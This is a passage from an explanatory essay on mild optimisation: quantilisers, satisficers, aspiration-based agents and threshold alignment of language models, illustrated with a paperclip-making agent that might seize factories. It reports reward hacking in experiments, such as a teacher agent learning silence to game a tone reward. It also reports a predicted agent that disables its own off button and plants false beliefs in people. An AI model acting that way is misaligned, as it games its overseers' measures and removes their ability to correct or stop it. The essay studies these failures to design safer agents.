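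Ordinary plans may be safe only on average. Suppose half of them do 100 units of unforeseen good and half do 100 units of unforeseen harm. When people choose the plans, the good and harm cancel out on average, but a quantiliser whose top fraction contained only harmful plans would do 100 units of harm every time. That harm would still be within Taylor's limit, which is based on the harms in the base distribution without subtracting the benefits.

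### A threshold on people's plans is a quantiliser

The last column of the table comes from a satisficer. Plans A, B, C and D pass the expected-utility rule with t = 9. They have the highest expected utility of all the plans, and together they make up 75.1% of what people would do. Sampling only from the people's plans that pass is therefore exactly quantilising with q = 0.751. A searcher that draws plans from people's distribution and takes the first acceptable one chooses each plan with the same probability.

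An agent that samples from plans people would make has a 1 in 751 chance of seizing the factories, compared with one in four for an agent that picks uniformly from the acceptable set. Splitting the seizure into 97 variants doesn't change the first agent's chance, because the variants share the original 0.1% probability.

The guarantee weakens when few of people's plans pass:

| Threshold t | Share of people's plans that pass (q) | Limit on harm, relative to people | Chance of D |
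|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 9 | 0.751 | 1.3 times | 0.13% |
| 9.7 | 0.251 | 4 times | 0.4% |
| 9.95 | 0.051 | 20 times | 2% |
| 11 | 0.001 | 1,000 times | 100% |

A satisficer's designer sets t, and q then depends on how often people come up with good enough plans. With a quantiliser, the designer sets q and accepts the resulting threshold. If the task required an expected utility of 11, a 0.1-quantiliser would still mostly choose presses and raffle tickets, and usually fail. A designer who wants both guarantees could have the agent decline any task for which less than a tenth of people's plans pass.

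*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. It also warns that performance seems to improve as the designer accepts more risk, until the agent fails, possibly suddenly. In the paperclip case, lowering q from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the chance of a seizure from 1% to 10%, and at 0.001 a seizure is certain.

Operators can change this setting without noticing. Turner pointed out that they would probably rerun a quantiliser until it did something interesting, so the base distribution also has to be safe *given that* the plan does something interesting. Suppose the operators of the 0.1-quantiliser that ranks by expected utility keep rerunning it until it makes more than ten clips. Each run has about a 1% chance of a successful seizure and a 0.5% chance of a winning raffle ticket, so the result they accept comes from a seizure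 two times in three.

### People, and models of people

Nobody has a list of the plans people would make, so in practice the base distribution would be a model trained to imitate people. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an agent can stay close to such a model while behaving nothing like the people it imitates. A good imitator gives reasonable probability to everything people do, but it may also give some to things they never do. If people would never seize the factories but the imitator puts the chance at 0.1%, a 0.1-quantiliser seizes them 1% of the time, ten times the imitator's rate. A quantiliser that sampled from people's actual plans would never seize them.

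The paper's main theorem concerns an idealised imitator that considers every computable explanation of people's behaviour and gives more weight to those with short programs. When something unprecedented happens, the imitator assigns some probability to people behaving quite differently from then on, and more if the new behaviour is simple. Getting as much reward as possible from then on is simple to describe, so an agent can wait for a simple unprecedented event and then pursue nearly maximal reward without departing far from the imitator. How far it must depart depends on how hard the event and the reward are to describe, and hardly increases with more training data. Developers of self-driving cars face a milder form of this problem, because new road conditions keep turning up however much data they collect.

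Another critic dismissed quantilisers as equivalent to maximisers that can only use plans with short descriptions. If q is 2^−n, roughly 2^n samples from the base distribution should include one from the top fraction q, and writing down that sample's number takes about n bits, so "Carry out sample number m" is a short plan that performs just as well. Conversely, if the base distribution consists of random computer programs, a program n bits long has a probability of roughly 2^−n, so the quantiliser can find it. The critic believed researchers had already found that limiting what an AI can output was inadequate.

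The comparison helps in judging how much freedom a small q gives. A q of 0.1 corresponds to about 3 bits, and a q of one in a billion to about 30. But it only shows that the two agents perform equally well. Taylor's limit on harm doesn't apply to the maximiser, because the maximiser always takes the same plan. The second half of the argument also needs a base distribution that favours short programs. Cohen and colleagues' idealised imitator favours them, but the distribution of people's own plans need not. The objection is therefore more serious for a learned base distribution than for people's own plans.

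Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious imitator. It keeps several plausible models of the people and gives each action the lowest probability that any model assigns. If one model gives a seizure 0.1% and another gives it zero, the imitator gives it zero. The remaining probability goes to asking a person for help. As long as one of the models is correct, no action gets more probability than the people would give it, so Taylor's limit would again hold for a quantiliser that uses this imitator as its base. But the imitator takes too much computation to run, and the researchers had no practical approximation to test.

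The base distribution also affects whether a quantiliser hands control to a maximiser. MIRI argued that a quantiliser would avoid doing so if people rarely did. If 0.1% of people's plans involve building a maximiser, a 0.1-quantiliser builds one at most 1% of the time. The share of such plans might be much higher in a base distribution drawn from software engineers, some of whom train optimisers for a living. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantiliser has no special reason to keep quantilising when it improves itself or builds another agent.

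### A hundred days of paperclips

Suppose the agent needs paperclips every day for 100 days and chooses each day's plan with q = 0.1. It has a 1% chance of a seizure each day and a 63% chance of at least one over the 100 days. People choosing independently each day would have a 9.5% chance of at least one over the same period.

Quantilising the whole 100-day schedule at once makes a seizure more likely. Schedules with at least one seizure make up 9.5% of what people would do, and all of them rank in the top tenth, so the agent chooses one of them 95% of the time. Both methods stay within ten times the human rate, but the base distribution is not safe enough for so many decisions.

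Another weakness of choosing day by day is that a particular sequence of n choices can be up to (1/q)^n times as likely as under the base distribution, because each choice can be up to 1/q times as likely. If the total harm is the sum of each day's harm, it still stays within 1/q times the base total, but some harms come from the combination of choices. In Taylor's example, an AI buys or sells one share every minute. The base distribution gives each option an even chance, so no single choice can become more than twice as likely. Another computer happens to record the choices as ones and zeros and runs them as a program after a million minutes, so the AI's trades could spell out the code of a dangerous AI.

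Vanessa Kosoy, an AI safety researcher, extended quantilisation to sequences of decisions by attaching the unknown harm to states of the world instead of whole plans. Her agent compares the share of time it would spend in each state with the share under a trusted policy. It then maximises

expected reward − η × (largest ratio between the two shares),

where η sets how cautious it is. If people spend 0.1% of their time in control of other people's factories and the agent would spend 1%, that ratio is 10. Kosoy proved that a computer can find such a policy in a time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, so the task is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. Her method assumes that harm adds up state by state. It could deal with the share-trading AI only if the states included the recorded choices, because people would almost never reach a record containing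 that program.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) provides some experimental support for comparing states. In four realistic environments and a small grid world, agents trained on an imperfect reward scored lower on the true reward than the policy they started from. Penalizing agents for visiting different states than that policy did could prevent this and still allow some improvement.

### Early tests with games

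*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) studied an agent that chooses at random among states whose observed reward is high enough. If only a few of those states have false rewards, the agent usually picks one whose observed reward is accurate. It may get much less observed reward than an ordinary learner, but it often gets more true reward.

Carey tested quantilisers on human demonstrations in three games with deliberately imperfect rewards. In Mountain Car, the goal was to get a car to the finish quickly, but the agent was rewarded for being far to the right. In Hopper, a one-legged robot had to stay up and move forward, but it was rewarded for leaning forward. In Video Pinball, the reward was the ordinary score, while the true goal also penalised trapping the ball between two bumpers. Carey collected 901 human runs of Mountain Car, 3,835 of Hopper and 380 of Video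 Pinball, ranked them by the imperfect reward, and trained small neural networks to imitate the top-ranked fraction.

The reinforcement learning agents exploited the reward in all three games, and the quantilisers scored better than they did on the true measure. The quantiliser with q = 0.01 did much better than plain imitation in Hopper, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two games. The theoretical guarantee applied only to Video Pinball, where the hidden part of the goal could only lower the score. The mixed results against imitation may be partly because the networks only approximated the distribution they were supposed to sample from.

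### Keeping a language model close to its starting point

Developers of language models commonly train them to earn a high score from a *reward model*, a second network that predicts what people will approve of, while penalising departures from a reference model. The usual measure of departure is the KL divergence. For a new distribution π and a base distribution b, it is

KL(π‖b) = sum over x of π(x) × ln(π(x)/b(x)).

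KL divergence averages the logarithm of how much more likely each output has become, whereas a quantiliser limits the ratio for every output separately. The difference matters for rare plans. A 0.1-quantiliser makes each output at most ten times as likely, so its KL divergence is at most ln 10, or about 2.3. But an agent that maximises expected clips under that same limit on KL divergence can choose plan D 43% of the time, while the quantiliser chooses it 1% of the time.

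Cohen and colleagues tested what a model can do within such a budget by training an agent to play a teacher in a conversation with a student. They rewarded the agent for the positive tone of the student's replies. Mixtral, a language model, played the student and also served as the reference model. With a total budget of 20, the agent learned to say nothing, because the student's empty reply to silence counted as neutral and earned half the maximum reward. With a budget of 10, it partly succeeded in doing the same. It used most of the budget on the first few replies, and staying silent after that used almost none. GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained teacher in 89% of comparisons with the first agent and 85% with the second.

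A budget of 10 is larger than it sounds, since it permits a quantiliser with q of about 1 in 22,000. The researchers doubted that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who stayed silent in that way. The agent was probably exploiting the imitator's uncertainty, though the experiment didn't confirm the theorem's claim that such behaviour is simple *because* it earns nearly maximal reward.

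A KL penalty still helps when the reward is unreliable. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) found that models trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty, while models trained on a reward model that gave low scores where it was unsure did better without it. Correcting the reward can therefore sometimes replace keeping the model close to the base model, if the correction covers the outputs the model will actually find.

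### Taking the best of n samples

*Best-of-n sampling* is a simpler method that resembles quantilising more closely. A language model writes n answers, and the one a reward model scores highest is returned. An answer can be returned only if it is among the n samples, so the method makes it at most n times as likely. Drawing ten plans from people and taking the best gives plan D a 1.0% chance, practically the same as quantilising with q = 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) found that best-of-n comes close to the best possible trade-off between reward and KL divergence, while two common training algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fall short of it.

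Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed how a larger n can make answers worse. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they limit the shortfall from a good comparison policy to

C/n + √n × ε,

where ε is the reward model's typical error on the base model's answers and C measures how rare good answers are among them. The first term falls as n grows, because the samples are more likely to include a good answer. The second rises, because they are also more likely to include a bad answer that the reward model overrates. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy improved at first and then declined as n increased.

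Their remedy is close to a quantiliser. It gives zero probability to answers that score below a cutoff, and it multiplies the base probability of each answer above the cutoff by an amount that rises in proportion to its score. A quantiliser would multiply all of these probabilities by 1/q. They proved that, with a fixed degree of caution, performance never drops below a certain level, no matter how many samples the method uses.

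Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, proved that under fairly general conditions the true reward changes direction at most once as n grows. A designer can therefore search for the peak, but needs some answers with known true rewards to do so. They also tested a softer rule that makes high-scoring answers more likely without always taking the top one. In a test with a small language model, they made the reward model wrong only about the top 5% of 60,000 answers. From about n = 50, the tuned version of this rule earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-n. When a reward model was always at odds with the true reward, sampling from the base model and ignoring the score worked best.

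The closest test of a satisficer's selection rule is a simulation in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026), where an automatic check determines which candidates are acceptable. In the base distribution, 39% of candidates are safe and pass, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the check correctly rejects the other 60%. The reward model greatly overrates some of the unsafe candidates. When the agent took the highest-scoring acceptable candidate, the share of unsafe choices rose from 2.3% with one sample to 99.96% with 8,192, and the average true reward fell from about 0.79 to 0.20. An agent that picks at random among the acceptable candidates makes an unsafe choice 2.5% of the time (1 in 40), however many it draws.

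## Can a target range with separate safety criteria settle the choice?

An agent that picks at random among acceptable plans is only as safe as the distribution it draws from. Jobst Heitzig and his colleagues want the agent to use explicit safety criteria instead. SatisfIA, the research project Heitzig leads at the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, designs agents around *aspirations*, which are ranges that certain quantities should fall into. In the project's example, an AI that manages the climate must keep global warming between zero and two degrees without lowering global GDP. Many plans might achieve this, so the agent chooses a safer one.

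SatisfIA calls this approach fundamentally different from satisficing, because a satisficer still has a utility function on which more is better. The two are closer mathematically. Dima and colleagues point out that if the upper end of the range is the highest total the agent can reach, the agent starts out as a kind of satisficer. Their design differs from satisficing when the upper end is lower than that, and when separate criteria guide the choice among plans that meet the range.

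A goal can cover several quantities at once, such as buying ten apples or oranges, in any mixture, for at most €1 each. These quantities can include the probability of an event, so a designer can ask for 9 to 11 paperclips on average, with at least a 95% chance of success and at most a 1% chance of a fire.

### Passing the target from step to step

Suppose the only requirement is an average of 9 to 11 clips. In the morning the agent orders wire, either from a reliable supplier who always delivers or from a cheap one who delivers two-thirds of the time. If the wire arrives, the agent can make either 9 or 18 clips in the afternoon.

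The agent first works backwards to find the *feasible interval* at each point, which runs from the lowest to the highest average it could still achieve. In the afternoon, with wire, the interval is 9 to 18, so it is also 9 to 18 for ordering from the reliable supplier. It is 6 to 12 for ordering from the cheap one, and ordering nothing always gives 0. For the morning as a whole, the interval is 0 to 18. The target lies inside it, so the task is feasible.

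Suppose the agent picks the cheap supplier. The target of 9 to 11 fits inside the interval of 6 to 12, so the agent keeps it. The agent will make nothing if the wire doesn't arrive, so it has to aim higher if the wire does. The middle of its target, 10, lies two-thirds of the way from 6 to 12. The agent moves the middle to the same relative position between 9 and 18, which is 15, and keeps the width, so its afternoon target is 14 to 16. Averaged over both cases, the agent makes between 9.3 and 10.7 clips, which is within the original range.

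In the afternoon, neither 9 nor 18 clips falls within the target of 14 to 16. The agent freely chooses one of the two, say 9, and mixes it with a *counteracting* action on the other side of the target, here 18. It gives the freely chosen action the highest probability that keeps the average within the target, which is 4/9, since 4/9 × 9 + 5/9 × 18 = 14. When a freely chosen action already meets the target, the agent takes it. With the reliable supplier, it could have made 9 clips for certain.

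With several quantities, the feasible intervals become multidimensional regions. Dima and colleagues approximate each region with a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent. The agent may need several counteracting actions. The algorithm needs d + 1 reference policies to draw these shapes for d quantities. In 1,000 simulated worlds for each d from one to eight, it found them in fewer than 2d + 1 tries on average.

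If the initial target overlaps what is feasible, the algorithm guarantees that the expected totals fall within that target. This holds because every target the agent carries forward is feasible, and the average of the targets for the possible next situations lies within the current target. The agent can therefore decide one situation at a time and still make decisions that are consistent with each other.

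The guarantee assumes a finite world in which the agent always knows the current state and the probability of every result, and can never return to an earlier state. Including the time in the state satisfies the last condition, since no moment occurs twice. Knowing all the probabilities is a much stronger assumption. Dima and colleagues report preliminary experiments in which an agent learned what it needed for a single quantity, but with a learned model the guarantee depends on the model's accuracy.

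Even a perfect model guarantees only the average outcome. With the cheap supplier, the agent makes no clips 33% of the time, nine clips 30% of the time and 18 clips 37% of the time, so the actual number is between 9 and 11 only 30% of the time. In a more alarming example from Heitzig's group, an AI asked to restore the climate could toss a coin between causing an ice age and causing a runaway greenhouse effect, weighted so that the expected temperature is exactly right. The algorithm can avoid this by using intermediate actions, but the range alone would permit it.

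### From four plans to two

Dima and colleagues use their safety criteria to make some actions more likely than others. If g₁(a), g₂(a) and so on are the scores of action a on the various criteria, with higher scores for worse actions, then

probability of a ∝ exp(−β × [α₁g₁(a) + α₂g₂(a) + …]).

The weights α₁, α₂ and so on set the relative importance of the criteria, and β sets how strongly the total loss affects the choice. At β = 0 the agent ignores the criteria and chooses uniformly, and as β grows it comes closer to always minimising the loss. Dima and colleagues advise against strict minimisation because they want to avoid the unintended consequences of optimisation. They also expect that a randomly chosen adequate action is unlikely to be special in a harmful way.

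The next table applies this to the seven paperclip plans, including D2, which seizes every factory to make ten clips. The target range is 9 to 11 expected clips, the required probability of success is 0.95, and the loss is the resources used, with a total weight of 1.

| Plan | Expected clips | Within 9 to 11? | Success at least 0.95? | Resources | Chance of being chosen |
|---|---:|---|---|---:|---:|
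| A: new press | 9.6 | yes | yes | 2 | 88% |
| B: new press with a check | 9.9 | yes | yes | 4 | 12% |
| C: raffle ticket | 10 | yes | no | 1 | 0 |
| D: all factories | 999,000 | no | yes | 1,000,000 | 0 |
| D2: all factories, ten clips | 9.5 | yes | yes | 1,000,000 | practically 0 |
| E: old press | 8.64 | no | yes | 1 | 0 |
| F: nothing | 0 | no | no | 0 | 0 |

The range admits A, B, C and D2, and the success test removes C, the raffle ticket. The remaining plans have relative weights of e⁻² for A, e⁻⁴ for B and e^−1,000,000 for D2. The range excludes plan D only because D makes too many clips, so the resource score has to protect the factories from D2. If the agent picked uniformly among these three plans instead, it would choose D2 one time in three.

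That protection depends on the weight:

| Weight β | Chance of A | Chance of B | Chance of D2 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 0.000001 | 42% | 42% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 55% | 45% | practically 0 |
| 1 | 88% | 12% | practically 0 |

A designer could set a weight of 0.000001 by accident, because it gives the same result as a weight of 1 with resources measured in millions of units. Heitzig's group has suggested avoiding this by fixing the odds between the most and least likely actions. If those odds are 1,000 to 1, the agent chooses D2 about 0.05% of the time, whatever the units. But if the list contains 97 ways of carrying out D2, the chance rises to 4.6%.

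A high weight β makes the agent more likely to exploit mistakes in the score. Suppose the message that tricks every factory owner into handing over control leads to ten clips reliably enough to pass both tests. Its resource score is only 0.5 units. If the agent can choose among A, B, D2 and the message, it sends the message 80% of the time at β = 1 and 39% of the time at β = 0.1. Lowering β further can't bring this below 25%.

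### A one-in-a-million seizure

The upper end of the range limits how often the agent can carry out plan D. The number of clips is never negative, so if the average is at most 11, the chance of making a million clips is at most 11 in a million. A satisficer with only a lower threshold has no such limit.

As with Armstrong's doubly bounded satisficer, the agent can still accept a plan with a small chance of D. Suppose it runs the new press but has a one-in-a-million chance of seizing all the factories instead. This mixture makes about 10.6 clips on average and succeeds 96% of the time, so it passes both tests. It uses about 3 units of resources on average, which scores better than the checked press. The risk from a single choice is tiny, but a million agents following this policy would produce one seizure on average.

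The algorithm can avoid this mixture by scoring each candidate action before mixing. Plan D then gets its full score of 1,000,000 and is almost never a candidate if there is an alternative. But sometimes there is no alternative. Suppose there is no raffle ticket, the range on clips is the only requirement, and the agent's freely chosen action is to do nothing. Plan D is then the only available action that averages more than 10 clips, the middle of the range. The agent would use it as the counteracting action about nine times in a million, just enough to raise the average to 9.

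### What should the criteria measure?

Resources are a convenient loss for the table, but Heitzig's group hopes to find more general criteria that don't require a detailed account of human values. This has proved harder than it sounds. In one of the group's examples, an agent has a week to collect fourteen apples and can harvest or eat at most six a day. The group tried two simple penalties, both meant to discourage extreme actions:

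- The first penalised a target near the edge of an action's feasible interval. The agent harvested six apples on each of the first two days and two on the third, then lay in the grass.
- The second penalised large harvests. The agent did nothing for four days, harvested two apples on the fifth and then had to take six on each of the last two days.

With the two penalties added together, the agent still harvested six on the first day. The group attributed this to the one-step horizon of both penalties.

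*Disordering potential* looks further ahead. It measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried, or if it malfunctioned. Dima and colleagues use entropy, the standard measure of unpredictability, and calculate it backwards from the end:

H(s) = ln [sum over actions a of exp(H(s, a))].

Here H(s, a) is the entropy still possible after action a, including any randomness in what a leads to. In a world without chance, H(s) is the logarithm of the number of different futures the agent could bring about from state s.

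Suppose running the press leaves the agent nothing more to decide, while seizing the factories lets it make any one of 97 products. The press scores 0 and the seizure scores ln 97, or about 4.6. If this is the only criterion and its weight is 1, the agent is 97 times as likely to run the press as to seize the factories. This result depends on the agent choosing step by step. If it drew from a list of 98 complete plans instead, each of the 97 plans that involve seizure would be 1/97 as likely as the press, so together they would be as likely as the press.

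The measure also counts unpredictability caused by other people, so a plan that left them with less influence over events could get a better score. A designer would need to rule out such plans separately.

A second criterion is the distance from a default policy, such as one learned from people doing similar tasks. For a single choice, giving this criterion a weight of 1 makes the probability of each acceptable plan proportional to how often people choose it. If people choose A 50% of the time and B 20%, as in the base distribution used for the quantiliser, the agent chooses A 71% of the time and B 29%. The agent never chooses D2 if people never do. Since A and B make up 70% of people's plans, the agent's expected hidden harm is at most 1/0.7, or about 1.4, times the expected hidden harm of people's plans.

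Dima and colleagues also suggest reducing the variance of the total, a measure of how reliably the agent performs. The variance in clips is 3.84 for A, 0.99 for B and 4.75 for D2. With a weight of 1 on variance alone, the agent chooses B about 93% of the time and still seizes the factories 2% of the time. A criterion based only on clips gives the agent little information about what happens to the factories.

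### Turner's objection and Heitzig's reply

In 2021 Turner argued that no clever rule based on expected utility avoids the tendency to seek power that his theorem describes. When a reader pointed Heitzig to this work, he replied that the argument seemed to assume that the agent chooses uniformly at random among policies. His own agents would instead select plans by explicit safety criteria.

Heitzig was wrong that the theorem assumes a uniform choice, but other information can take a design outside the theorem, as he said. A score for resources does this, because it penalizes seizing the factories whatever the agent wants to make with them.

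Some additional criteria do not have this effect. Suppose, as before, that the press and the 97 seizures all succeed with probability 0.96, each for a different product. If the agent wants cars instead of clips, the seizure that makes cars has the same variance as the press had when the agent wanted clips. A rule that combines expected utility with variance therefore treats that seizure as it treated the press, and Turner's ratio still applies. A criterion avoids the ratio only if it distinguishes a press from a seizure by something other than how well each serves the goal.

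Heitzig also had his own reasons to reject a plain random draw. Harmful ways to meet a goal may not be rare enough, and drawing from all possible policies may take too much computation in a complex world.

Another reader thought the danger came from conflicting goals, not maximisation. An agent that wants only a few trillion paperclips might still decide that the surest way to get them is to remove people's ability to interfere. Heitzig answered that the system should reject such a task because it would probably conflict with other people's goals, and that a human jury might have to approve the plans of the most powerful systems. He described aspirations as potentially necessary for safety, but not as a complete plan for it.

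I think the reader's objection is strong when every plan that meets the target range is extreme. Like the least-resources rule, the safety criteria alone can't make the agent turn down a task. A designer can fix this by also setting a range for resources, say at most 5 units on average. Then, if only D2 meets the target range, the agent can report that the task is infeasible.

### Who chooses the criteria and the weights?

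In all these versions, designers decide which criteria to include and how to weigh them. When the scores are added, a good result on one criterion can make up for a terrible result on another. Heitzig's group considered limiting this with filters. One filter would keep only actions whose loss is in the lowest tenth of the range between the best and worst available, and the next criterion would then apply to the actions that remain. With resources as the loss, this filter would keep A and B and remove D2. The group acknowledged that a combined score might still omit something important and so become another misspecified objective. It therefore recommended keeping some randomness at the end.

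These formulas use resources, disorder and distance from human behaviour as proxies for the interests of the people who live near the factories. None of them measures those interests directly, so the designer has to judge how good each proxy is.

Heitzig's later work addresses this more directly by measuring what people are able to do. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, define a person's power by the range of goals the person could reach:

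power = log₂ [sum over possible goals of (chance of reaching the goal)²].

The chance is lower for goals that take longer to reach. A factory owner who can choose freely among four products has 2 bits of power, and one who can only watch the agent make paperclips has 0. Squaring the chance favours reliable options, so a goal the owner could reach half the time counts a quarter as much as one the owner is certain to reach. The agent doesn't need to know what the owner wants, but it does need a model of how people would behave if they had each goal.

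The formula for total power across people gives extra weight to those who have little. At one setting of its inequality parameter, no gain to one other person with 1 bit can make up for reducing someone from 1 bit to 0. At a higher setting, even gains to several people cannot make up for it. Heitzig and Potham derive the general form of these equations from stated principles, but six parameters remain value judgements, and a seventh sets how strongly the agent pursues the total.

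Heitzig and Potham's agent *softly maximises* long-term human power, so it is more likely to choose actions that it expects to increase that power more. This departs considerably from SatisfIA's position that goals for powerful AI systems should not refer to any function to maximise. Heitzig and Potham keep the maximisation soft because the metric will almost certainly miss some important aspects of power, and full maximisation could drive those to undesirable extremes.

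Some of the agent's predicted behaviour is attractive, such as asking for confirmation before irreversible actions and usually letting people pause it. But in most versions of one simple model, the agent disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another when accurate beliefs would make cooperation harder. An earlier version of the work, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025), includes a learning experiment in a small grid world and calls for tests in large environments with real people.

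Heitzig and Potham also mention using the metric as a constraint, for example by requiring that human power never fall below its starting level, though they warn that this may sometimes be impossible. Such a constraint would suit the paperclip agent better. It would rule out plans D and D2, because the factory owners lose their options under them, and the agent could still choose between the presses.

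### Language models with thresholds and an objective

Heitzig's early designs apply the target range to the task and use safety criteria to choose among the plans that remain. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) reverses these roles for language models. Its method, SITAlign, makes a model's answers as helpful as possible while keeping their average harmlessness score above a set threshold, with a penalty for departing from the original model.

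The argument for a threshold starts from a small experiment in which the researchers generated 20 answers to each prompt with the model Zephyr-7B and scored them for harmlessness from −36 to 0. GPT-4 judged more than 90% of the answers scoring at least −12 to be harmless, so pushing the score much higher seemed unnecessary. SITAlign builds an answer one word or word fragment at a time. At each step, it takes ten candidates for the next piece, estimates how helpful and harmless the finished answer would be with each, and calculates how much extra weight harmlessness needs to meet the threshold.

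The researchers compared SITAlign with a method that maximises a weighted sum of the goals. On safety-related prompts, SITAlign's rate of wins and ties for helpfulness, as judged by GPT-4, was 22.3% better, and it still met the harmlessness requirement. The weighted method scored higher on harmlessness, so the gain came from giving up harmlessness beyond the required level. The pattern was the same when the threshold goal was humour or the faithfulness of summaries.

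This approach settles the choice by maximising, although *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* calls it satisficing. For the paperclip agent, the equivalent would be to maximise expected clips among plans that have a success probability of at least 0.95 and use at most 5 units of resources. That gives plan B, but only because the resource limit excludes plan D.

Because the threshold applies to an average, very good scores can also offset very bad ones. If a quarter of the answers scored −36 and the rest scored −4, the average would be −12. A designer who wants few harmful answers should instead limit the probability of a harmful answer.

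*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) studies the same division between goals to optimise and goals with a minimum, but applies it during training. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) applies a cap on average harm to best-of-n sampling. It picks the answer with the highest value of

helpfulness − λ × harm,

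and sets λ by calibration. In tests with Llama and Qwen models, a smaller λ broke the cap and a larger one gave up helpfulness unnecessarily. The designer therefore chooses how much harm to accept, and the method works out the weight. This is easier than guessing a penalty weight directly, because people can discuss an acceptable rate of harm more sensibly than they can discuss λ.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether thresholds can reduce over-optimisation, in which a model raises its score without giving better answers. They should help with the goals that have a threshold, since raising those scores above it brings no further benefit. The helpfulness score has no upper limit, so the model can still benefit from exploiting any mistakes in it.
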